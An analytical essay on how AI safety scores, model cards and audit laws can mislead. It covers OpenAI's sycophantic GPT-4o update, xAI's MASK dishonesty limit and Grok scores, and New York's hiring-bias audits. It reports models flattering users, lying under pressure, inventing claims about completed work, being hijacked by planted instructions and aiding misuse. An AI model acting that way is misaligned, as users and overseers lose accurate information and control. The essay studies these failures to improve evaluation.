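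A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company checked the update before launch. Staff ran it on question sets on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and experienced testers talked to it. Staff also used safety tests that could block a launch, mostly to check whether the model would help malicious users, and checked its answers on subjects such as suicide. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. The scores were generally good and the users liked it. Some of the testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it.

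None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI had never claimed that the safety tests covered sycophancy, so the tests weren't wrong.

The A/B test is harder to defend. OpenAI treated it as evidence that the update was good for users, but it measured whether they liked the update, partly by counting their thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI had also trained the update on such votes, so counting more of them was unlikely to reveal the problems with that training. OpenAI thinks the new reward based on votes helped weaken the one that had kept flattery in check.

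An A/B test is also bad at finding rare harm. Suppose that in one week a flattering chatbot talks one user in 100,000 into a disastrous decision. Among 500 million users, that would be about 5,000 people. A test on 50,000 users would have a 61% chance of including no such person, and a single case would barely change the average.

OpenAI published no safety score for the update. It hadn't announced the changes in advance, and it published system cards only for big launches. So the public saw no misleading headline figure, though good internal figures misled the people who decided to launch. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was overruling the testers because of automated tests and A/B results. OpenAI also said the launch was "the wrong call" and promised to add sycophancy tests and to block future launches on testers' impressions alone if necessary.

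The testers probably look a little more perceptive in hindsight than they were. OpenAI doesn't say how often they had felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

Elon Musk's company xAI, which now also trades as SpaceXAI, named loss of control as one of two main categories of risk in its risk management framework of 20 August 2025 (xAI, 2025). Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct an AI system or shut it down. For this risk, xAI's criterion for releasing a model was a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on a benchmark called MASK.

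MASK has 1,000 questions. A tester first asks the model about a fact in a situation where lying would be useful, for instance after telling it to speak for a company with a faulty product. The tester then asks about the same fact in a neutral setting and treats the answer as the model's belief. The first answer counts as a lie if the belief is consistent and the answer explicitly contradicts it.

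If $c$ is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief, and $l$ is the share of those on which it lies, the dishonesty rate is

$$d = c \times l$$

A model with a consistent belief on 70% of the questions could lie on 70% of those and score 49%, just inside the limit.

| Date of model card | Model | Dishonesty rate | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Grok 4 | 43% | MASK |
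| 26 August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | MASK |
| 19 September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | MASK |
| 19 September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | MASK |
| 17 November 2025 | Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 49% | MASK |
| 17 November 2025 | Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 46% | MASK |
| 7 April 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 27% | Modified MASK |
| 14 July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified |
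| August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified |

Grok 4 met the limit on the day the framework came out. Six days later a coding model exceeded it by more than 20 points, and xAI released it anyway. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) said the result raised no serious concerns because the company didn't expect wide use of the model as a general assistant, though it acknowledged that people could use it that way. A LessWrong post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objected that the limit contained no exception for a model's purpose, and questioned why loss of control would be less of a worry in coding. That seems right, because a coding agent edits files and runs commands, which gives it more opportunity than a chatbot to act on its own.

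xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that adding a short instruction to answer truthfully cut the dishonesty rate from 47% to 21% with reasoning, and from 63% to 54% without it. xAI deployed the model without such an instruction, although the company's framework had listed telling models not to deceive users as a safeguard. xAI recommended that developers add the instruction themselves if truthfulness mattered in their application.

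Grok 4.1 was barely inside the limit. On 1,000 questions, a model with a true rate of 50% would score 49% or lower about a quarter of the time. xAI wrote that honesty training had reduced how often Grok 4.1 lied. That may be true compared with the same model before that training, but both versions of Grok 4.1 scored worse than Grok 4.

Unlike OpenAI's safety tests, this figure was explicitly presented as a measure of the danger in question. xAI then released two models that had failed the test by its own standard, although one had failed only in its non-reasoning mode. This was not a case of a good score concealing a loss of control.

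The value of the warning is disputed. The same critic, in a Substack version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, argued that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", which is disastrous harm from an AI system that pursues goals people didn't intend. A model that recites a false statement because someone told it to may even be too obedient, which is nearly the opposite of being out of control. But people who supervise AI agents often depend on the agents' own reports of their actions, so a model that gives false answers under pressure is harder to supervise. MASK seems to me relevant to loss of control but much too narrow to serve as a measure of it.

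### Lower rates on a different test

The falling dishonesty rates in 2026 are hard to interpret because xAI kept changing the test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 27% for the new model on a modified version of MASK, compared with 43% for Grok 4. xAI had published the same 43% for Grok 4 on the original version, so unless it ran Grok 4 again on the modified one, the comparison mixes two tests. xAI nevertheless described the new model as "significantly more honest".

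xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) uses another version, MASK-Rectified, which doesn't count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This is a sensible correction, since an actor reading a villain's lines isn't lying. But it could account for most of the fall from 27% to 0.67%, and xAI gave no score under the old rules. As with the wider category of ambulance calls, readers would need both scores for the same model to separate the new grading from any new honesty.

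The rate then rose to 1.90% for Grok 4.6. If the revised test still has 1,000 questions, that is 19 lies instead of about seven, a larger increase than chance would usually produce.

By this time xAI had dropped the limit. Its December 2025 framework had kept the limit in the same words (xAI, 2025), but the version in force from 30 June 2026 bases the final decision on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence" (xAI, 2026). The Grok 4.5 card describes the dishonesty rate as a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

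Dropping a bad limit can be an improvement. xAI's limit of half was a very lax standard for honesty, and a company that uses judgement can respond to a problem its chosen benchmark misses, which OpenAI failed to do in April 2025. But critics could identify xAI's breach in August 2025 only because the company had published both a limit and a score. Under the 2026 framework, outsiders who disagree with a release can't show that it broke a numerical rule.

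xAI has also published a measure that suits coding models much better. FalseClaimBench compares what an agent claims to have done with the actual state of the files, and a higher score means fewer invented claims. Grok 4.5 scored 84%, against 65% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. xAI built and ran this test itself, and lists it in the card under coding abilities instead of safety. A limit on this kind of dishonesty in 2025 would have made it much easier to accept that MASK was the wrong test for a coding model.

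### Sexualised images from Grok

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Some of the images were of minors, according to *Grok and @grok on X*, a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families. The assessment adds that Grok's integration with the social network X lets harmful content spread widely.

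xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published in November, had reported that the model answered 7% of harmful requests with reasoning and 5% without. The company summarised this as refusing "almost all harmful requests in chat mode". The test consisted of several thousand single messages in six languages, and a second model judged the replies. The card contains no test of image generation.

The earlier Grok 4 Fast card lists the crimes that this test covers, starting with child sexual abuse material and child exploitation and later including violence, hacking, drugs and weapons. The list does not include sexual images of adults made without their consent, so the refusal rate did not cover what happened with images of adults. The phrase "almost all harmful requests" could still have misled readers, since few would guess that it left out this kind of harm.

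Images of minors are different because xAI had put the subject at the top of its list and described separate filters for it. A reader could reasonably have concluded that Grok would refuse to make such images. I think this is a gap between the report and the event, but a limited one, because the figure was for text replies and xAI didn't claim in the card to have tested pictures.

The April 2026 card is harder to excuse, because by then the danger was public knowledge. xAI notes in the card that Grok 4.20 can generate images through a tool called Grok Imagine, but it reports a 0% violation rate on the same text test and gives no result for images. The improvement from 7% to 0% was therefore no evidence that the danger had gone. The company may have tested and restricted the image tool separately, so the missing result doesn't prove that the danger remained.

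Later cards report a 0.0% failure rate on child safety for both Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, without giving the number of prompts. If a model has no failures on $n$ independent prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

at the usual 95% confidence level. That is 1% for 300 prompts and 0.03% for 10,000. For a harm this serious the difference is important, and a reader can't work out which applies.

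### A perfect score above two worse ones

xAI's April 2026 card also contains a clear divergence that has nothing to do with images. The table compares it with the November card, using the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering.

| What the test measures | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered in chat | 7% | 0% |
| Malicious tasks carried out with tools (AgentHarm) | 14% | 30% |
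| Successful attempts to hijack the model (AgentDojo) | 5% | 33% |

AgentHarm tests whether a model with access to tools will commit fraud, harassment and other crimes when asked. AgentDojo tests whether an attacker can divert a model from its task by planting instructions in the material it works with. A company that let Grok read its customers' emails would care far more about the AgentDojo result than the AgentHarm one.

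Alongside these results, xAI wrote that its safety training "is able to greatly improve the adversarial robustness of our system" and judged that the model did not pose significantly more risk than earlier ones. xAI may have been thinking of the disguised chat requests, which the model handled very well. In an automated audit, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 32% of scenarios where its operator's instructions encouraged it, up from 20% for Grok 4.1. xAI partly attributed this increase to the model having become better at following instructions. Differences in how xAI set up the tests could also explain some of the increase in the two tool-use rates.

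xAI deserves credit for printing the bad numbers in the same table as the good one. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the company pitched its next major model, Grok 4.5, more as a tool for coding and agentic work than as a chatbot, and that model's card includes neither AgentHarm nor AgentDojo. The two tests disappeared just as the risk they measured became more relevant.

### Scores that led to a safeguard

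Other safety figures in these cards served their purpose. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the model scored 60% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, on which human experts had scored about 22%. This score measured something close to the danger, and xAI responded to it. The company called biology its area of highest concern and put filters on all its products to block help with biological and chemical weapons.

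In November 2025 xAI published results for an improved filter. It missed 3% of plain requests for restricted biological knowledge and none of those about chemistry. When the requests included an attempt to trick the filter, it missed 20% of those about biology and 12% of those about chemistry. The framework's limit for requests for restricted knowledge was an answer rate below 5%, but it doesn't specify whether that applies to plain requests or to those that try to trick the filter. With the filter alone, the answer rate would meet the limit on plain requests and far exceed it on the others, although the model behind the filter might refuse some of the requests that got through.

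The same November card corrected an earlier mistake. xAI had described its refusal test as multilingual, but its previous cards had reported results only for the English prompts, with answer rates of 0%. With all six languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 5% to 7%. Part of that rise probably came from better checking, as it did when Gujarat's auditors started reporting more pollution. Disclosing the mistake suggests that xAI cared about more than the number.

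Even good safety figures are less useful to outsiders if they are published after people have started using the model. Nolan (2025) reported on 17 July in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card. The published card is dated 20 August. The delay was shorter a year later for Grok 4.5. Axios reported its launch on 8 July 2026, and its card is dated 14 July.

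### Failures that nobody sees

A list of cases like these overstates how often tests fail, because the public sees the harm that released models cause but rarely hears about models that developers held back because of a test.

Suppose developers test 1,000 candidate versions of their models, 20 of which are dangerous. The test catches 16 of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 5% of the safe ones.

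| | Blocked | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous versions | 16 | 4 |
| Safe versions | 49 | 931 |

Suppose a safety test stops 16 of 20 dangerous model versions, and the other four are released and cause harm. The public sees only those four, so a critic could truthfully report that every model that caused harm had passed the test. That would be equally true if the test had caught only two of the 20, or 19. To tell these tests apart, people need to know how many dangerous versions each one stopped.

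Announcements of cancelled releases don't provide that number either. In this example, only 16 of the 65 blocked versions would have done harm, so about three quarters of the cancellations prevented no harm, and outsiders couldn't tell which ones. Developers also have a reason to publicise their caution, because it makes them look responsible, but when they quietly retrain a model after a test, it doesn't make the news.

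OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update has the same limitation. The company had released five major updates to the model in about a year and often tested many small adjustments for each, but its post describes one failure in detail and omits the number of candidates its checks had rejected. Without that number, the episode is good evidence that the tests were poor at detecting flattery, but it provides little evidence of how well they worked overall.

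Developers could make their safety reports much easier to judge by publishing a yearly count of the versions they tested and the number they blocked or retrained, along with the test that led to each decision. They could do this without revealing how to misuse a model.

### What a 2026 model card contains

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, from August 2026, combines the company's own test scores, results from outside organisations and expert judgement. It's much longer and more detailed than the cards of 2025, but a reader has to keep track of who produced each claim.

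It thanks 14 evaluation partners, including Scale AI and Artificial Analysis, but most of the outside results concern abilities such as engineering design. Little of the safety evidence came from outside xAI. In the safety sections, the only score for Grok 4.6 marked as an outside organisation's work is from Scale AI's test of refusing requests about radiological and nuclear weapons. Grok 4.6 scored 97.9%, the same as its predecessor, while its scores on xAI's own tests for biological and chemical weapons both rose to 100%. Because the tests differ, these results don't show that xAI graded itself generously.

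xAI also gave outside evaluators a version of the model without safeguards, and reports that they "corroborated" its findings on hacking ability. The card doesn't name them or give their numbers. For Grok 4.20, outside testers had received an early version of the model, so even a full account of their results might not have described the one that people used.

The scores themselves point in different directions.

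| Share of requests that the model wrongly helped with or mishandled | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| General harmful requests | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Self-harm and crisis conversations | 0.50% | 0.84% |

xAI's model card reports that successful jailbreaks fell by about 95% on one test and more than doubled on another. A press release could accurately cite either result. The standard set of attacks includes some that xAI discovered itself. The company may have trained the model to resist those while it remained weak against others, but the card doesn't include enough information to tell.

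xAI's July model card ranked Grok 4.5 first on CyberGym, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, with a score of 80.4%. It listed Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 0%, and xAI explained in a footnote that Opus had refused the tasks. In August xAI used rivals' published results from tests without safeguards, where these were available. Opus rose to 78.1%, and Grok 4.5, now at 79.0%, fell behind two OpenAI models, although neither Opus nor Grok had changed. The first chart had compared Grok's ability with Opus's refusals, so a reader could easily have mistaken a working safeguard for a lack of skill.

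Safety reports depend most on judgement in their conclusions. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the virology test, and xAI concluded from its tests of dangerous knowledge that the model offered "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". In 2025, when Grok 4 scored 60%, the company had treated virology as its area of highest concern. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier test used only text and the later one includes images, and xAI's experts may have had good reasons to worry less. A multiple-choice or troubleshooting test can't show whether someone could build a weapon, so an expert has to judge what the score implies about that risk.

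The card states that the model is below the safety thresholds defined in the company's framework. The published June 2026 framework mentions thresholds and risk tiers but gives no numbers for them, so readers have nothing to compare the score of 67.4% with.

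## AI rules that turn a number or an audit into compliance

China has set national numerical safety thresholds for generative AI services. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. It requires at least 90% of the answers sampled from a service to be free of the 31 kinds of risk it lists.

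### China's question banks

The list of risks begins with political content, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or harming the national image. It then covers violence, pornography, discrimination, commercial offences such as leaking trade secrets, and violations of other people's rights, including harm to their health. The last two items, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, apply to services in sensitive fields such as medicine. The list does not mention help with chemical weapons or hacking, though an examiner could presumably count some of that as endangering national security. A high score therefore mostly shows that a chatbot avoids content the Chinese authorities object to, which overlaps only partly with the dangers that Western safety tests cover.

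An appendix explains how to run the test. The provider builds a bank of questions and updates it at least monthly. Testers draw questions from the bank at random, and both people and software check the answers. Two smaller banks test whether the service refuses when it should and answers when it should.

| What the test measures | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the listed risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% |
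| Refusals of questions it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% |

Of these figures, only the 90% appears in the main text of the standard. The rest are in the appendix, which is labelled "for reference".

The standard is based on a technical document from February 2024. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, that document explained how to do the security assessment that China's rules on generative AI require. The contents page of a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that it already had separate sections on the two kinds of question bank. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* describes the document as applying to providers that carry out safety assessments, so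 companies were expected to test themselves. The new standard is also meant as a reference for regulators and outside evaluators.

The pair of refusal limits is the best part of the design. Many safety benchmarks reward refusal without penalizing unnecessary refusals. Here, a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first refusal test but fail the second. The questions it should answer must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as gender and health, so a crude filter that blocked every mention of ethnicity would probably fail too.

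The 90% limit is an average over all the questions, so a service can meet it and still do badly on particular risks. The appendix requires at least 50 questions on each of 17 political and discrimination risks, but only 20 on each of the other 14. Those minimums total 1,130 questions, and the provider can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. The seven risks concerning other people's rights, which include health, reputation and privacy, might therefore have only 140 questions among them, or 7% of the bank. A service could fail all 140, answer everything else acceptably, and pass with about 93%.

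The provider also writes the questions, so it can include easy ones and may have trained the model on them. The standard suggests using a bank of risky test questions "to optimize the model" and then retesting it. It doesn't say this should be the same bank used for the assessment, but a company that builds both could easily let them overlap. MLCommons keeps half of its prompts secret to prevent this. A Chinese regulator could similarly test each service on questions the provider has never seen.

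Companies helped to write the standard as well as the questions. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are among the drafting organisations. They know which tests are practical, but they also had an interest in limits that their own services could meet. In its introduction to the English translation of the 2025 standard, CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models.

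A percentage threshold can also allow many failures when the total is large. For each type of training data, such as text or images, the appendix requires a manual check of at least 4,000 items, of which at least 96% must be acceptable. A company that trained a model on a billion documents could meet that requirement even if 40 million of them contained illegal or harmful material.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of services' scores under the standard and their behavior with real users. Without one, it isn't possible to say whether the 90% limit has made Chinese chatbots safer or only better at answering questions like those in the banks.

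### New York's impact ratio

By contrast, New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a number but sets no minimum for it. The law has applied since July 2023 to automated tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses one must hire an independent auditor every year to test it for bias by sex and race. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

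The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio. If $r_g$ is the share of applicants in group $g$ that the tool selects, and $r_{\max}$ is the share in the group it selects most often, then

$$\text{impact ratio}_g = \frac{r_g}{r_{\max}}$$

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and a hiring tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The ratio for women is their selection rate divided by the men's, which is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a longstanding rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with Local Law 144, though it would risk trouble under other discrimination laws.

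Missing data can change the ratio a lot. Suppose another 20 women applied in that example without stating their sex. If the tool rejected them all, it advanced only 40 of 120 women, and the true ratio is 0.67. If it advanced them all, the true ratio is 1. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits and found that 83% of them lacked the race or sex of some applicants. They calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if these applicants all belonged to the group in question, which they acknowledge is an extreme assumption. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the rest, the share fell to 28%.

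Many tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer interviews only the top scorers. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median. The auditor reports a reassuring ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, 14 men and six women, the ratio for interviews, the outcome that matters to applicants, is 0.43.

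Some audits tested very little. An auditor may use test data when an employer has too little data from real applicants, and about one in six audit reports did so. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. When scores are random and there are enough made-up applicants, about half of each group scores above the median, so the ratios are all close to 1 however biased the tool is.

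Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can legally post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Pooling may be the only way for a small employer to get enough data, but a candidate can learn almost nothing from such an audit about how that employer uses the tool.

Even so, more than half of the 116 published audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, always in a comparison involving race. An earlier and much smaller collection contained only nine such ratios among 386. Employers that published bad results gave the public information it wouldn't otherwise have had, which was the purpose of the law.

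### When silence isn't a breach

That earlier collection comes from *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The study can't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people. Two employers could use identical software, and only the one that admitted to relying on it heavily would need an audit.

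Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a breach. Of the 267 employers that had jobs open in New York, 14 had posted an audit. If only those 14 used a tool that the law covers, all of them had complied with the duty to publish, but if 140 employers used one, 90% of them had not. The researchers couldn't tell which was the case. Their sample also came largely from employers that recruit Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent the city.

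When the researchers contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, though it used them elsewhere. That might protect applicants in the city, or it might just return them to human recruiters whose biases nobody audits.

Auditors interviewed for a related study said that clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them. The fine for not posting is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. Employers therefore have a financial reason to withhold bad ratios, even though this breaks the law, and to publish good ones. As a result, the published ratios are likely to look better than those for all the tools in use.

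DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement of the law up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department mostly waited for complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department.

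The department's own findings would have given a compliance figure of about 97%. The comptroller's figure could be as low as 47%, although some of the 17 problems may concern the same employer, and a potential problem isn't a proven breach. As in Gujarat's pollution audits, a second review of the same cases changed the result far more than another year of the original checks would have.

The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It also has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research division, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), in which the law firm WilmerHale warned its clients in November that the department was taking an interest in algorithmic decisions. Better enforcement should produce more notices and more careful audits. But it can't do much about employers that say their tools fall outside the law unless the department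 asks to see how they make decisions. The department has promised to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools, among other methods.

Illinois took a different approach. Since January 2026, its employment law has made it a civil rights violation to use AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect, as the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains. An employer can't defend itself merely by showing that it posted an audit. But a rejected applicant rarely knows how a tool treated other applicants, so someone still has to collect the figures that New York wanted to make public.

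### Rules for the most powerful models

Lawmakers writing rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, have mostly avoided pass marks. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of $10^{25}$ training calculations to determine which models are presumed to need stricter treatment, not which are safe. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories that develop those models agree to define their own levels of risk and explain which they consider acceptable. They report to the European Commission and normally have to bring in outside evaluators.

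A developer could therefore set itself a limit as lax as xAI's limit on dishonesty. The Commission has more power to object than xAI's critics had. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine companies that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The effect of those rules depends largely on whether the Commission uses its powers to question a developer's threshold or only to check that the developer has one.

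Illinois will require annual audits of frontier developers from 2028. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety plan and whether the plan was any good. An auditor who checks only the first would be doing what Facebook's assessor did, which was to test the controls that management had described. A company with a weak plan would pass such an audit more easily than one with an ambitious plan.

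California's SB 813 and the idea of an auditor registry deal with who does the audits. A registry could keep out people who lack expertise or have a financial stake in the company they audit. But Gujarat required its auditors to hold certificates, and many still reported false readings. A registered auditor also has to decide how to test a model. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that New York's rules left auditors to work out how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. These choices are harder for a frontier model, which can do thousands of things, than for software that ranks job applicants.

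The White House accord of September 2026, which six technology companies signed, is voluntary. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could keep its promise to have an auditor by appointing a friendly one, and no court could order it to do better. Companies may still take such promises seriously, particularly when their rivals have made the same ones.

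None of these arrangements has a record of results yet, so any claim that one of them reduces harm, or that it is useless, is a prediction. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for about four months, the accord is newer, and the Illinois audits haven't started.

### A number or an argument

The main alternative to a fixed threshold is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, a developer might argue that its model can't help a novice make a biological weapon because it lacks the knowledge, or because filters block the relevant answers and users can't get around them. A reviewer then looks for the weakest step in the argument.

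A safety case connects a test to the danger much better than a score does. A company can report a 97% refusal rate without explaining why 97% is enough, but a safety case has to include that explanation. A safety case can also use several kinds of evidence and address a new risk without waiting for a committee to add a test question about it. For harms as rare and severe as a biological attack, no regulator knows what pass mark would be right.

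The developer who writes the argument also wants to release the model. A long document can seem convincing because each step is plausible, but if the argument depends on four independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is only about 81%. The argument is much stronger if any one of four safeguards would be enough by itself, so a reviewer needs to work out which kind of argument it is. Checking this takes experts, and many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them.

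Other industries have used safety cases for decades, with mixed results. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that preparing it had become a paperwork exercise. The safety case was full of errors and missed the main dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

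A fixed threshold is cruder but harder to dispute. Anyone can see that 85% is less than 90%, and a small company knows in advance what it has to achieve. But its simplicity also makes it easy to train for, and a company that reaches 90% has little reason to examine the other 10%.

Regulators could combine the two approaches by requiring a safety case in which the developer commits to numerical limits before running the tests and explains what result would make it delay a release. A developer could still pick lenient limits, but it would have to defend them before knowing whether its model could meet stricter ones. A fixed minimum makes most sense for harms that are common enough to count and easy to recognise, such as answers that encourage self-harm. China's pair of refusal limits would be worth copying for these harms, with the regulator choosing the questions.

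### Evaluators inside the company

Developers choose what to include in a score or a safety case before outsiders see it. An evaluator who works inside the company can also see failed tests, internal versions of a model, and staff who disagree with a decision. Such an evaluator might have asked why OpenAI overruled the testers who felt uneasy about its GPT-4o update, and could count the models the company held back because of safety tests. When a model may behave differently because it detects a test, records of how the company's staff use it are some of the best evidence available.

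Companies can reasonably object that an embedded evaluator could leak trade secrets or dangerous information, and could slow down work that isn't risky. The objections from the public's side are more serious. Evaluators who share an office with a development team for a year may start to see things as the team does, and they may hesitate to publish criticism if the company can end the arrangement. They may also miss the worst problems despite their access, as Albuquerque's police monitor missed the alleged bribery scheme despite years of access.

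An evaluator's contract would therefore matter as much as working on site. The company shouldn't be able to dismiss evaluators for an unwelcome finding or choose which records they see, and evaluators need the right to tell a regulator, and in most cases the public, what they found. Without those protections, a company could use the evaluators' presence as a sign of safety, just as it uses a high score.

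It will be hard to measure whether any of this works for frontier developers, because there are so few of them. The Gujarat trial had enough factories to compare two kinds of audit, but a regulator can't learn much by randomly dividing a handful of AI companies into two groups. New York has many employers and could run a proper experiment now. It could assign auditors at random to half of the employers that say they use hiring tools, recheck a sample of the results, and see how many impact ratios fall.
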